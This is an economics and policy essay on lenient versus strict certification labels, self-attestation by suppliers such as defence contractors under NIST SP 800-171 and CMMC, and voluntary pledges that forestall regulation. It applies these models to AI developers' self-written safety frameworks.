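A seller cannot pass off a lenient label as a strict one if buyers know the difference, but it can still choose between them. *A Model of Forum Shopping* (Lerner and Tirole, 2006) analyses this choice for a sponsor with an idea to promote, such as a company that wants an industry to adopt its technology as a standard. The sponsor picks a certifier, which examines the idea and decides whether to endorse it, and users then decide whether to adopt it. Some certifiers care more about sponsors and others more about users, and users know which are which. The sponsor is unsure how good its idea is, so it risks rejection if it picks a tough certifier.

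The sponsor's best choice is the most lenient certifier that users will still believe. Suppose an idea's quality is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 10, and users will adopt an endorsed idea if endorsed ideas average at least 6. The sponsor can then choose a certifier that endorses everything above 2, which gives it an 80 percent chance of endorsement. If the idea is less appealing for other reasons, users might demand an average of 8. The sponsor then needs a certifier that rejects everything below 6, and its chance falls to 40 percent. It could instead offer users a concession, such as a lower licence fee. If that reduced the required average to 7, the sponsor could choose a certifier with a cutoff of 4 and have a 60 percent chance.

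So informed users limit how lenient a certifier can be, and the sponsors with the most attractive ideas can use the most lenient certifiers. Chiao, Lerner and Tirole found patterns consistent with this among real organisations in *The Rules of Standard Setting Organizations*. Organisations friendlier to sponsors demanded fewer concessions from them, and the standards that went to friendly organisations tended to be better. A lenient certifier is therefore not always a sign of a bad product. But Farhi, Lerner and Tirole (2005) showed in *Certifying New Technologies* that an endorsement is effective only if the certifier gives enough weight to users' interests.

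Lerner and Tirole are also sceptical about regulating the choice of certifier. In their model, regulation cannot improve on private choices for mildly attractive standards, and partial regulation of attractive ones makes society worse off. These results assume that the users who judge the certifier are also the people harmed if it approves something bad. That is reasonable for technical standards but not for timber, because most people who buy wood products live far from the forests where the harm occurs.

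### An industry label against an activists' label

A lenient label can take adopters from a strict one even when every buyer understands both. *Competing Environmental Labels* (Fischer and Lyon, 2014) shows this with a model in which two organisations choose their standards strategically. Activists set one standard to maximise total environmental improvement, and an industry association sets the other to maximise the industry's profits. The market has many firms, whose costs of improvement differ. Buyers pay more for greener products, but each further improvement adds less to the price. Certification is always accurate. Without a label, buyers cannot see what a firm has done, so no firm improves anything.

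If only one label exists, it is stricter under quite general conditions when activists set it than when the industry association does. The association stops raising its standard when its members' profits peak, while activists continue until the improvement lost from firms that drop out equals the improvement gained from those that stay. The assumption about motives has some empirical support. *Noisy Ecolabels and the Provision of Public Goods*, a study of 51 agricultural labels, found that industry-sponsored labels had less stringent requirements.

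Fischer and Lyon work through a case in which firms' costs per unit of improvement are spread evenly from 0.1 to 1.1. The total improvement in the table is each label's standard multiplied by the share of firms that meet it, added up over both labels.

| Labels available | Activists' standard | Firms adopting it | Industry standard | Firms adopting it | Total improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
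| Activists' only | 9.0 | 15.6% | – | – | 1.40 |
| Industry only | – | – | 2.16 | 43.2% | 0.94 |
| Both | 9.0 | 8.4% | 1.53 | 42.3% | 1.40 |

The strict label loses nearly half its adopters because they gain more from the lenient one. For a firm with a cost of 0.2, the activists' strict label brings a price of 2.30 and costs 1.80, for a gain of 0.50. The industry's lenient label brings only 0.93 but costs 0.31, for a gain of 0.62. The firm therefore switches, and its improvement falls from 9 to about 1.5, even though its customers know exactly what it has done. A firm with a cost of 0.5 would never have adopted the strict label, so taking the lenient one raises its improvement from zero to 1.5. In this example, the losses from firms that switch and the gains from new adopters cancel exactly, so the lenient label has no net effect on the environment.

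The case also shows why market share is a poor measure of displacement. The industry label ends up with 42 percent of firms, but only 7 of those percentage points come from the activists' label. The other 35 come from firms that would otherwise have had no label. Counting the full 42 percent as displacement would overstate it about sixfold.

The exact balance disappears when costs are not evenly spread. Fischer and Lyon simulated many other markets, and in all of them the industry set a looser standard when it faced a rival label than it would have set alone, and the activists' label lost market share. The activists loosened their own standard in some markets and tightened it in others, and the environment was worse off whenever they loosened it. In one market, buyers paid mostly for the first small improvements and most firms had middling costs. The activists lowered their standard, but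 their share still fell from 80 percent of firms to 20, and the environment did much worse than with their label alone. In another market, where buyers' willingness to pay levelled off more slowly, the activists raised their standard, and the environment benefited even though their share fell from 16 percent to 5.

Competition between the two labels did more good when they attracted different groups of firms, and more harm when they attracted the same firms. Fischer and Lyon therefore suggest that a second label may help in a young industry, where only a few specialists can improve cheaply, and do damage later as firms' costs converge.

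### TRUSTe and adverse selection

In Fischer and Lyon's model, certifiers never admit a firm that falls short of their standard. But if nobody checks properly, companies with the most to hide can get in, and they have the most to gain from looking respectable. The label may then also suffer from adverse selection, which means that it attracts those companies in particular.

Edelman (2009), in *Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications*, tested for this among websites. TRUSTe sold privacy seals that sites could display, often on registration and checkout pages. Edelman measured how sites behaved using data from SiteAdvisor, a company that tested websites automatically. Its systems gave each sign-up form a separate email address and counted the messages that arrived. They also installed programs offered by the sites on isolated virtual computers and checked for spyware. Edelman matched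 these results to certifiers' membership lists for about half a million of the most popular sites.

Of the 924 sites with a TRUSTe seal, 50 (5.4 percent) proved untrustworthy, compared with 2.5 percent of sites without one. Untrustworthy sites were more likely to have the seal, with 0.38 percent holding it compared with 0.17 percent of trustworthy sites. A visitor who knew these figures should therefore have trusted a site slightly less on seeing the seal, although almost 95 percent of sealed sites were trustworthy.

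Edelman found that sites with seals still failed automated tests more often, by a statistically significant margin, after controlling for popularity and type of site and then looking only at sites that had forms or downloads. These checks matter because large commercial sites might be more likely both to buy seals and to fail the tests, since they have more forms and downloads to test.

The membership seems to have deteriorated over time. None of the 28 sites on the January 1998 list was untrustworthy, compared with 1.8 percent of the full list two years later and 3.4 percent in January 2006. Edelman argues that reputable early members gave the seal a good name, and that worse sites could profit from it because visitors were slow to revise their opinion. The historical figures are less secure than the main comparison because he had no record of how sites behaved in the 1990s and assumed that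 they had always behaved as they did when SiteAdvisor tested them.

TRUSTe relied mainly on the sites' own assessments and on user complaints. It had received 3,416 complaints since January 2003 and concluded that none required a member to change anything. It also depended on fees from the companies it certified, so turning an applicant away cost it money.

TRUSTe replied that SiteAdvisor was not "an authority on privacy" and sometimes erred towards calling sites untrustworthy. It also said that one of the four bad examples Edelman had named was on its member list only because of a database error. The first objection is partly fair, because a site could send its users hundreds of emails a week and still comply with TRUSTe's rules. Edelman argued that users took the seal as a general sign of good conduct. If they did, the problem is the gap between the rules and what users expected. He did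 not show that TRUSTe had misapplied its rules, and he disclosed that he sat on SiteAdvisor's advisory board.

BBBOnLine offered a stricter seal. It required applicants to belong to a local Better Business Bureau and have a satisfactory record of handling complaints, and it evaluated them in more detail. Only 3 of its 287 sites in the sample, about 1 percent, were untrustworthy, although with so few sites the difference from unlabelled ones could be chance. BBBOnLine had issued 631 privacy seals, while TRUSTe had more than 1,500 members. BBBOnLine later closed its programme to new applicants, apparently because so few sites had joined. This is the result we would expect from the numerical example, but BBBOnLine also had a backlog and a slow approval process, which may have kept some sites away. Researchers could run Edelman's comparison on any scheme with a public membership list, such as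 Responsible Care, the chemical industry's programme.

### Forest certification

In the best-known contest between a strict and a lenient label, the lenient one did not take over the market. Greenpeace, the World Wildlife Fund and other groups founded the Forest Stewardship Council (FSC) in 1993, after governments failed to agree on a forest convention at the Rio Earth Summit. A year later, the main American timber industry association created the Sustainable Forestry Initiative (SFI) as an alternative that gave its members more flexibility. The two labels look similar, and Harbaugh and colleagues use them as an example of how buyers get confused. By the reasoning above, SFI should have taken over because it was cheaper and easily mistaken for FSC.

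The lenient side did become larger. Fischer and Lyon report that in 2012 the FSC had certified 143 million hectares, while SFI and other schemes under an umbrella body, the Programme for the Endorsement of Forest Certification, had certified another 232 million. The larger figure covers the whole group of schemes, not SFI alone. It also doesn't show how much land the FSC lost because, as the model shows, many of those owners might never have met its standard. Some forests also carry two certificates, and an owner who adds the SFI label and keeps the FSC one has not left the strict standard. Fernholz, Bowyer and colleagues (2021) report in *Forest Certification Update 2021* that double certification has expanded, which they regard as wasteful.

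The FSC's strict label survived, and the industry's lenient one became stricter. *Comparing Forest Certification Schemes* (Overdevest, 2010) attributes the change to rivalry with the FSC and presents forestry as a case of ratcheting standards. This is the best evidence in this literature against the fear that a lenient label must drag standards down. It also conflicts with Fischer and Lyon's simulations, in which the industry always responds to an activists' label by setting a weaker standard than it would have chosen alone.

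One likely reason for the difference is that real activists campaign against weak labels. In 2005 a group of them took out a full-page advertisement in the *New York Times* calling the SFI "a historic greenwashing effort". Fischer and Lyon left such campaigns out of their model but suggested adding them. Campaigns can help buyers learn which label is stricter and make a weak label embarrassing to carry. The industry can then protect its label's value by tightening the requirements. TRUSTe had critics too, but its stricter competitor was small and soon stopped accepting members.

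Both forest schemes added requirements over the years, but the FSC added more, and its additions were more likely to cost forest owners money. An industry standard can therefore become stricter while falling further behind its rival. Without the FSC to respond to, the industry might have had a weaker standard or none at all, though this is hard to know.

### Developers that write their own labels

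These models weren't built for AI, and some of their assumptions fail there. In Fischer and Lyon's model, countless small firms choose between two labels that other organisations run. Only twelve AI developers have published safety frameworks, and each wrote its own, so there is no shared strict label for a developer to abandon. A developer that wants a more lenient standard can edit its own framework, as xAI and Google DeepMind did in 2025, whereas a timber firm would switch labels. Percentages also mean less with so few companies. The activists' label in the worked case kept 8.4 percent of firms, which would be about one developer out of twelve.

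The models of confused buyers fit better because the frameworks vary widely, and a customer who checks only that a developer has one treats very different promises as the same label. In the numerical example's terms, one developer pays 6 and another pays 1 to satisfy the same customer, so the first has a reason to loosen its framework.

There is little sign yet that this mechanism caused the loosening so far. Anthropic did not list inattentive customers among its reasons for the 2026 changes. Competitor clauses also let one developer's conduct directly affect another's duties, whatever buyers know or believe. The label models leave out this effect, so they may understate how quickly standards could fall among a few developers that watch one another closely.

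Lerner and Tirole's result about attractive products probably applies to AI models too. Customers who badly want a capable model will accept a certifier friendly to the developer, and a developer that assesses itself is about as friendly as a certifier can be. Lerner and Tirole's reassuring conclusions about private choice are harder to apply, because the harms that safety frameworks address, such as an attack with a biological weapon, would fall mostly on people who never bought the model. A customer could understand a lenient framework perfectly and still have no strong reason to object.

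There is less evidence of adverse selection in AI. The joint pledges are the closest thing to a common label, since every signatory makes the same promises and no outside body checks who deserves to sign. A Seoul signatory that never published a framework can point to the same signature as one that did. But careless developers are not obviously more likely to sign. Members of the Frontier Model Forum published more evidence of keeping the White House commitments than the other companies did, so Forum membership, if treated as a label, shows if anything the opposite pattern to TRUSTe's seal. A proper test would compare signatories with similar developers that refused to sign, which is difficult because most leading developers have signed something.

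A shared strict label for AI could still appear, but its effect would depend on the order in which labels arrive. In Fischer and Lyon's model, adding a strict label to a market that has only an industry one always helps the environment. It also raises the industry's profits, because firms that can improve at low cost can then stand out. That depends on buyers who will pay extra for the stricter label. To adopt such a label, an AI developer would have to submit to a standard it could not rewrite, and it has little commercial reason to do so while its customers accept its own framework.

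## When buyers accept a supplier's own word

A customer may accept a developer's own framework for reasons other than carelessness. Checking a supplier takes money, time and expertise, and much of the harm that a check would prevent may fall on other people. For example, the US Department of Defense (DoD) relied for years on contractors' own statements about their cybersecurity. Its inspectors later recorded what the contractors had neglected and why the offices buying from them had not checked.

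### When a check is worth its cost

A self-interested buyer checks a supplier only if checking costs less than the buyer expects it to save. The expected saving is the probability that the check prevents a loss, multiplied by the size of the loss and by the share the buyer would bear.

Suppose an outside inspection costs $50,000, and there is a 10 percent chance that the supplier has a serious hidden weakness, which will cause a $2 million loss unless an inspector finds it first. A buyer that would bear the whole loss avoids $200,000 in expected losses by inspecting, so it pays for the inspection. A buyer that would bear a tenth of the loss avoids only $20,000, so it doesn't pay for one. The supplier then shows both buyers a label, and they come to believe the chance of a weakness is only 2 percent.

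| | Buyer bearing all of the loss | Buyer bearing a tenth |
|---|---|---|
| Expected loss avoided, no label | $200,000 | $20,000 |
| Decision | Check | Don't check |
| Expected loss avoided, with label | $40,000 | $4,000 |
| Decision | Don't check | Don't check |

The label changes only the first buyer's decision. If the label is sound, this buyer sensibly saves $50,000. If it is worthless and the chance of a weakness is still 10 percent, the buyer has given up $200,000 of protection to save $50,000. The second buyer would not have checked anyway, so we could learn little about why it bought from finding a certificate in its files.

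Checking is also worth less when no supplier offers anything better. If the buyer can't do without the product, an inspection prevents a loss only if the supplier fixes what the inspector finds. If suppliers fix the problems half the time, the first buyer's benefit from checking when there is no label falls from $200,000 to $100,000.

The person who signs the contract may have different interests from the organisation. A purchasing officer who holds up a project to inspect a supplier has to answer for the delay, while one who accepts the required certificate can point to it if something goes wrong.

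Buyers can solve part of the problem by sharing the cost of an inspection. If ten buyers each bear a tenth of the loss, one inspection is worth $200,000 to them together and costs them $50,000, or $5,000 each. But sharing doesn't help if a single buyer bears a tenth of the loss and the rest falls on people who aren't buyers.

### Defence contractors and the 110 security requirements

Since October 2016, the US Department of Defense has included a cybersecurity clause in all its contracts. It requires contractors that hold controlled unclassified information (sensitive but not secret material, such as technical data with military uses) to follow NIST SP 800-171, a list of 110 security requirements from the National Institute of Standards and Technology. A company bidding for a contract attests that it complies or will comply. The standard was compulsory, unlike an AI safety framework, but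 contractors judged for themselves whether they met it.

In 2018 the Secretary of Defense asked for an audit. The inspectors selected 26 of the 12,075 contractors with contracts worth at least $1 million, then dropped 17, some because a contract had expired or the company kept no such information on its own networks. They added one contractor from an earlier audit and tested security at nine companies in all, which they identified only by letters.

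The DoD Inspector General's *Audit of Protection of DoD Controlled Unclassified Information on Contractor-Owned Networks* (2019) describes gaps at all nine contractors in the use of multifactor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity besides a password. Two did not use it on their networks, and seven did not use it on every workstation. The audit's summary puts the number of contractors with these gaps at seven, but its detailed findings name nine. Seven contractors allowed weak passwords, and six were slow to deal with known vulnerabilities.

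The contractors' explanations often involved money or convenience. Contractor D left idle computers unlocked for an hour because employees complained about entering their passwords too often. Contractor H allowed three more guesses at a password every 25 minutes, without limit, to reduce its help desk's workload. It had installed a tool to record network activity but set it up for only 18 of more than 200 machines and other assets because it lacked storage. Contractor G said it might need up to three years to meet the whole standard.

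The results for nine companies chosen in this way cannot be used to estimate a failure rate for all 12,075. Some of the findings are open to dispute. The NIST standard requires idle computers to lock but sets no time limit, and the inspectors compared contractors with a 15-minute limit that did not bind them. A contractor could also satisfy the clause with a plan to introduce a missing control, so a missing control did not always mean a false statement. But a buyer who took the attestation as proof that all the controls were working would have been wrong about all nine companies.

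Later inspections found similar problems. The DoD Inspector General's *Common Cybersecurity Weaknesses Related to the Protection of DoD Controlled Unclassified Information* (2023) summarises five audits of 29 contractors, including two that worked on AI data and technology for the department. In all five, contracting officials had no process for checking that contractors complied. The audits made 116 recommendations on cybersecurity weaknesses, and 24 recommendations about officials' oversight were still open in October 2023, some after four years.

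### Why the buying offices did not check

Several officials told the inspectors in 2019 that checking would cost too much. The Defense Contract Management Agency said it lacked the resources to review every contractor it oversaw, and US Transportation Command said the same about visiting contractors' sites.

The Missile Defense Agency and a naval command thought their contracts gave them no authority to inspect a contractor's network. A 2017 policy memorandum had encouraged this view by stating that the clause did not require the government to monitor compliance. Transportation Command said it had written its contracts after the department told industry in June 2017 that it would not require on-site assessments. It also said that changing the contracts would need every contractor's agreement. The department's contracting policy office replied that any buying office could have put stricter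 terms in its contracts from the start.

A third group thought they already had enough evidence. The naval command's lawyer considered Contractor B's self-certification sufficient oversight. An official at the Missile Defense Agency believed that Contractors H and I fully complied because they had written security plans describing how they would address their weaknesses. The inspectors had reported weaknesses at Contractor H in March 2018. The DoD Inspector General pointed out that nobody can judge from a plan whether the controls exist and work.

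The lawyer and the missile official clearly accepted a supplier's own word, since they treated its document as enough. The missile official's reasoning is close to what critics fear about AI, because a safety framework is also a statement of plans. The other officials are weaker examples. The Army Corps of Engineers' representative saw no need to ask for a security plan, but he also said he did not know the clause. An Air Force official was waiting for instructions.

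The department's structure probably meant that someone other than the contracting office would bear the loss, though no official is recorded as saying so. An inspection would have taken up the office's own staff time, while the theft of a weapon design would have harmed the armed forces as a whole. Individual officials may also have had little at stake. In a separate incident, classified information stayed on a commercial cloud and a webmail server for almost two years. The Inspector General recommended considering action against the contracting officer responsible for monitoring the incident, but the agency's director reviewed the officer's performance and found no reason to act. This is one case, and it concerned the response to a leak, not the acceptance of a certificate.

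In February 2019 the official in charge of defence acquisition concluded that assessing compliance contract by contract was inefficient. Many offices bought from the same companies, which is the argument for sharing the cost of a check. The nine contractors chosen from the 2019 sample held 3,374 contracts between them.

### Outside assessment, and its suspension

Later that year, the department announced the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC), a shared check meant to move away from what it called "self-attestation". It issued an interim rule in 2020, received about 750 comments, and began an internal review in 2021 that led to a simpler design. The DoD Inspector General noted in 2022 that the interim rule covered only contracts awarded or extended after November 2020. For those contracts, it required contracting officers to verify security.

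The final rule, the Department of Defense's *Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) Program* (2024), has three levels. At Level 1, companies with less sensitive information assess themselves each year against 15 requirements. Level 2 covers the 110 NIST requirements. Depending on the contract, a company either assesses itself or hires an approved outside assessor every three years. Level 3 adds 24 requirements, which government staff assess. A company can win a Level 2 contract with 80 percent of the maximum score if it meets certain critical requirements and closes the remaining gaps within 180 days.

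The department expected 8,350 medium and large companies to need an outside assessment. It planned for 135 assessments in the first year and 4,452 in the fourth. Until then government assessors had examined 357 companies. Under the new system, contractors would choose and pay their assessors, so the concern about friendly certifiers in Lerner and Tirole's model applies here too. Experts quoted in *Pentagon Needs More CMMC Third-Party Assessors to Increase Compliance Rates* (Host, 2026) said the programme needed thousands of assessors and had around 100.

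Outside assessment was due to become a general condition of relevant contracts on 10 November 2026. On 13 July, the department, which the Trump administration had renamed the Department of War, suspended the requirement. In *Forging the Arsenal of Freedom* (2026), the department blamed "prohibitive compliance costs", which it said were forcing innovative companies out of defence work. Self-assessment remained compulsory, along with some government-led assessments. In September the department told contracting officers to remove outside assessment from existing contracts and open tenders.

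MeriTalk's *DOD Codifies Pause of CMMC Phase 2* reports the Small Business Administration's cost estimates behind the decision. A small business that needed an outside assessment would pay $593,800 per certification, and one that could assess itself would pay about $388,600. If the two groups of companies are otherwise similar, the outside assessment accounts for about a third of the higher cost. The rest presumably pays for security controls and paperwork, which a company needs even if nobody checks them. A company that spends far less than $388,600 on self-assessment may be skipping some of that work.

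Under the buyer's rule, the department would have compared the cost of outside assessment with the losses it could prevent. The department did not estimate those losses in its announcement. It did identify a real risk to itself, since a military buyer that drives away small suppliers may be unable to replace them. Kirsten Davies, the department's chief information officer, also argued in September that compliance shows only a company's position at one moment and is not the same as security. Her point is fair, but it applies at least as much to self-assessment.

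The buyer may be causing some of the cost itself. In 2019 the inspectors found that buying offices often did not know which contracts involved controlled information and did not always mark it. Small contractors were still complaining about unclear and unnecessary markings at a congressional hearing on 18 November 2026, according to MeriTalk's *Small Defense Contractors Urge Pentagon to Fix CMMC Data Marking*. Lyndon Lattie, whose company has five employees, had received a quote of just under $200,000 to prepare for a Level 2 assessment, pay the assessor and make any repairs. He wanted the department to apply the standard to the information that matters, not lower it, and said its own task force agreed. By late October the task force had outlined short- and medium-term changes, according to Federal News Network's *RFI offers path forward for DoD with CMMC* (2026), but the suspension was still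 in place at the time of the hearing.

The defence case partly supports both sides of the argument about displacement. Accepting self-certification did not stop the department from writing a stricter rule, and the repeated audit failures gave it good reason to write one. But self-certification also made the stricter rule easier to suspend, because the department could drop outside assessment and still say, correctly, that contractors had to meet all 110 requirements. If the only alternative had been no assurance, suspending the rule might have been harder to defend.

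Some buyers kept asking for more than the US government did. MeriTalk's *DIB Organizations Continue CMMC Efforts Despite Phase 2 Pause* describes a summer 2026 survey in which only 23.3 percent of prime contractors said they were relaxing the outside-assessment requirement for their subcontractors, while 39.5 percent were undecided. Redspin, which ran the survey, sells these assessments, so the figures need some caution. Canada's defence ministry is also still moving towards outside assessment. It started with self-assessment in some contracts in 2026 and plans to add external assessors from spring 2027, according to MLT Aikins' *New Cyber Security Certification For Defence Suppliers* (2026). Canada has yet to face the costs that led the United States to stop.

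A defence contractor's word carries some legal weight, because under the False Claims Act a company that knowingly makes a false claim for government money can owe three times the damage plus a penalty, which in 2023 was up to $27,018 per claim. In November 2026 two related companies, ILC Dover and ILC Astrospace, agreed to pay $13 million to settle allegations that they had lacked required controls and submitted inaccurate assessments. Legal 500's *DOJ Reaches $13 Million False Claims Act Settlement With Defense Contractors* (2026) notes that the government did not allege any particular breach or attack. The threat of these penalties gives a buyer more reason to believe an attestation. But the alleged failings began in January 2018, almost nine years before the settlement, so the law did little to protect the offices that bought from these companies in the meantime.

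### What an AI buyer learns from a certificate

An AI developer that handles controlled information under a US defence contract must meet the same 110 requirements. They deal with matters such as passwords, staff training and fixing vulnerabilities, and none concerns what a model could help its users do. They are relevant to the theft of model weights, but a CMMC assessment covers only the systems that handle the government's information, and a developer may keep its weights elsewhere.

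The same problem arises with two documents that a corporate customer might request. ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard from 2023, sets out how an organisation should manage its work with AI, including how to assign responsibility and assess risks. An accredited auditor can certify that the organisation has such a system. A SOC 2 report is an accountant's opinion on a service provider's controls over security and, if the provider chooses, availability, processing, confidentiality and privacy.

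| Evidence | Who judges | What it can show | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIST SP 800-171 self-assessment | The supplier | Claimed protection of government information | Whether the controls work, and what a model can do |
| SOC 2 report | An accountant | Controls over customers' data and the service | What a model can do |
| ISO/IEC 42001 certificate | A certification auditor | A system for managing AI risks | Whether a particular model is dangerous |
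| Safety framework | The developer | Planned tests, thresholds and responses | Whether the developer followed the plan |
| Outside capability tests | An independent evaluator | How a particular model performed on dangerous tasks | Whether safeguards will hold in use |

An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate and a SOC 2 report both involve an outside check, so for the things they cover, they are stronger evidence than a supplier's own word. But a developer could hold both and still release a model that gives a novice substantial help with a biological weapon. ISO/IEC 42001 requires a company to assess its risks but lets it set its own criteria for acceptable risk. A customer who takes either document as proof that a model is safe makes the same kind of mistake as a visitor who took TRUSTe's privacy seal as a sign of general good conduct.

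A customer can use a questionnaire to ask about anything, including dangerous capabilities. But the supplier writes the answers, so a completed questionnaire is self-certification unless the customer demands test results or an outside report. Making the answers part of the contract at least gives the customer a legal claim if they prove false.

Insurers have some reason to question a developer's safety claims because they bear part of the loss, but only up to the policy limit. An insurer that covers a developer for up to $10 million would bear a thousandth of a $10 billion catastrophe, and nothing if the policy excluded that kind of harm. It therefore has good reason to require ordinary measures such as multifactor authentication, which prevent frequent, moderate losses, but much less reason to pay for tests of whether a model could help with a biological attack.

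Ordinary customers are in a similar position. A shop that uses a chatbot to answer shoppers' questions would suffer directly if the chatbot leaked their records or gave them false information, but hardly at all if a stranger used the same model to plan an attack. By the buyer's rule, the shop should ask about data security and accuracy first.

Safety frameworks mostly address risks other than a customer's own losses. Coggins and colleagues read OpenAI's 2025 framework as allowing, but not requiring, the company to evaluate privacy leaks, false information and unequal performance across groups. OpenAI describes the framework as only one part of its safety work, so it may well address these problems elsewhere. Still, a customer worried about its own losses would find little in the framework to help it choose a supplier.

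A government has more reason to look closely, because it answers for harm to the public as well as to itself. But that may not be enough. In the defence case, DoD stood to lose a great deal from poor security, but individual offices with few staff and uncertain authority decided whether to check. An office buying AI would also find checking harder. DoD's contractors all worked to one standard, so an inspector could ask the same questions everywhere. Each AI developer writes its own framework, so a buyer would have to decide whether the framework was any good before checking whether the developer had followed it.

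### Whether safety frameworks influence purchases

Direct evidence that safety frameworks influence purchases would have to come from purchasing documents, such as a tender that requires a framework or an official's note that a framework made further checks unnecessary. The studies of AI frameworks described earlier examined what developers wrote and disclosed, so they cannot show whether a framework ever won a sale. Without purchasing records like those the defence inspectors examined, the claim that AI customers accept frameworks as proof of safety rests mainly on analogy.

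Anthropic's removal of its general safety promise in February 2026 offers one possible test of whether customers had relied on it. If they had, some should then have asked for new assurances. If hardly any asked, they probably had not read the policy or did not care about that part of it. Sales figures alone would not show which, because a customer might regret the change and still find no better model to buy.

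The 2026 dispute between DoD and Anthropic concerned limits on how the customer could use Anthropic's models, not the thresholds in its safety framework, so it does not show a buyer penalising a supplier for stricter thresholds. A limit on use restricts the buyer directly, whereas a threshold mostly creates work for the developer, and the buyer notices it only if a model arrives late or with some abilities restricted. A military buyer could therefore object strongly to the limits and have no view on the thresholds.

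## How a voluntary pledge can forestall a law

Legislators, like buyers, can treat a company's promise as enough. They often act under pressure from voters and campaigners, who have limited time and money and stand to gain less from a law once a company has made a voluntary pledge. Companies can therefore forestall a law by acting voluntarily, so that legislators pass it later, in a weaker form, or not at all.

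### The smallest pledge that works

Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett (2000), in *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare*, modelled this as a contest between companies and citizens. Citizens would benefit from a law but have to pay to organise a campaign for it, so they campaign only if the law would add enough to the companies' voluntary efforts to outweigh that cost.

Suppose the law is worth 10 to citizens and campaigning for it costs them 4. With no pledge, they campaign because they end up 6 better off. If companies offer a pledge worth 5, citizens still campaign, because the law would add another 5, which is more than the campaign costs. A pledge worth 6 stops the campaign, because the law would then add only 4, no more than the campaign costs.

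| Cost of organising | Smallest pledge that forestalls the law | Citizens' net gain from a campaign if there is no pledge |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8 | 8 |
| 4 | 6 | 6 |
| 8 | 2 | 2 |
| 12 | None needed | −2, so they don't campaign |

The law is worth the same in every row, so what companies must offer varies only with how hard it is for citizens to organise. When organising costs more than 10, companies need no pledge because nobody would campaign for the law. If they make one anyway, they must have another reason, such as pleasing customers or staff, and the pledge can't have displaced the law.

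Real campaigns can also fail. If the campaign that costs 4 had an even chance of success, citizens would expect to get half of whatever the law added. A pledge worth 2 would then be enough to prevent the campaign, because the law would add 8 more, and half of that is 4, which is what the campaign costs. So companies can offer less when a legislature is deadlocked, even if the campaigners are well organised.

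Maxwell and colleagues tested part of their argument using data on toxic chemical releases. They used membership in conservation groups as a measure of the threat of regulation, and found that companies cut their releases when the threat grew. This supports the claim that companies do more when a law looks more likely. It doesn't show that the cuts prevented any law. A growing conservation movement may also pressure companies in other ways, such as through their customers.

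### When the public gains from forestalling

In the worked example, the smallest pledge leaves citizens exactly as well off as a campaign would have. They get a weaker result but save the cost of campaigning. Companies gain, since they would not offer a pledge that cost them more than the law. Maxwell and colleagues point out that companies here deter their opponents by making them better off, whereas in ordinary models of competition an established company keeps a rival out by making entry less rewarding.

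Thomas Lyon, one of the three, made the practical case for voluntary action in "Green Firms Bearing Gifts" (2003), an article in the magazine *Regulation*. He argued that legislation is costly for everyone involved and often produces inflexible rules, whereas companies that act voluntarily can choose their own methods. If the results disappoint, citizens can still campaign, using the resources they saved.

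This works only if citizens know what the pledge is worth. Suppose they think it is worth 6 and do not campaign, but it delivers only 2. A campaign would have left them with 6, so they end up 4 worse off. Dana and Nadler accept in *Regulation, Public Attitudes, and Private Governance* that self-regulation may save transaction costs, but they say its benefits depend on a genuine initiative and may be smaller than those of government regulation. AI safety frameworks are hard to value because most state few measurable thresholds.

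The option to campaign later may also be worth less than Lyon suggests. By the time citizens discover that the pledge has failed, their supporters may have moved on to other causes, which raises the cost of organising. If that cost rises from 4 to 9, a law that would add 8 in benefits is no longer worth a campaign, even though everyone knows that the pledge was weak.

The calculation also leaves out people who could not campaign. Suppose the law would be worth 30 to people with no say in it, such as foreigners, and the pledge gives them 60 percent of that. They lose 12 and save nothing, because they would not have paid for the campaign anyway. Forestalling the law would then be good for society only if companies saved more than 12. The same objection applies to AI, since an attack carried out with a model's help could kill people in countries that had no influence over its developer.

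### Waiting for companies to act

The calculation so far leaves out time. *Private Politics and Public Regulation* (Egorov and Harstad, 2017) models companies, activists and a regulator that can each act now or wait. In the model, the possibility of self-regulation saves administrative costs but also leads to delays.

The harm done while a government delays a law can easily exceed what the delay saves. If a problem does 3 units of harm a year, and a law that ended it would cost the equivalent of 5 units to write and enforce, waiting for companies to solve the problem is better only if they do so within 20 months.

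Egorov and Harstad also found that who benefits from self-regulation depends on whether a regulator is ready to step in. Without an active regulator, companies regulate themselves to avoid or end boycotts, and activists gain at the companies' expense. When a regulator is active, companies regulate themselves to forestall public rules, and they gain at the activists' expense. A pledge that would help activists under a passive government may therefore hurt them if the government was about to act.

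In Egorov and Harstad's 2015 working paper, a boycott makes self-regulation more likely if there is no public regulator, and public regulation more likely if there is one. Campaigning against companies therefore need not distract from campaigning for a law. The model fits the observation that the United States has more activism and self-regulation while Europe has more public regulation, but other explanations would too, such as differences between their legislatures.

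### How voters, activists and officials respond to pledges

These models assume that people want a law less once companies promise to act. *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?* (Malhotra, Monin and Tomz, 2018) tested this in survey experiments on environmental rules. The respondents were ordinary Americans, two groups of environmental activists, and two samples of government officials and their staff.

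| Group | Date | Completed the survey |
|---|---|---|
| People affiliated with Audubon, a conservation society | October–December 2013 | 2,374 |
| Signatories of an online climate petition | February 2014 | 1,722 of 10,710 emailed |
| US adults | April 2014 | 1,708 |
| Government officials, first sample | August–October 2015 | 923 of 10,200 emailed |
| Government officials, second sample | October 2016 | 608 of 10,397 emailed |

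Respondents each considered two to four issues. They first read the arguments for and against a strict rule and said whether the government should adopt it. They then imagined that companies had taken a voluntary step and answered again. Finally, the researchers changed the share of companies taking part and asked a third time. Most experiments compared a pledge by the whole industry with a pledge by half of it. They also varied the pledge's depth, or how much the companies promised.

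| Strict rule | Modest pledge | Ambitious pledge |
|---|---|---|
| Ban sales of bluefin tuna | No fishing in 20% of the tuna's waters | No fishing in 40% |
| Require new cars to do 60 miles per gallon by 2020 | At least 40 | At least 50 |
| Ban genetically modified food | Label it from 2020 | Label it from 2014 |
| Ban neonicotinoid insecticides | Train farmers to use them safely | Also stop selling to farmers whose crops attract bees |
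| Ban plastic containers for packaged food and drink | 30% recycled content | 70% |
| Ban wind turbines where birds may be at risk | 25% fewer bird deaths | 60% fewer |

Some of the modest pledges required very little. Malhotra and colleagues chose 40 miles per gallon because it was close to what existing rules required, and safety training went only slightly beyond the instructions on insecticide labels. But another modest pledge, to close 20 percent of the tuna's waters, would have been a large step when only 2 to 3 percent of the oceans had such protection.

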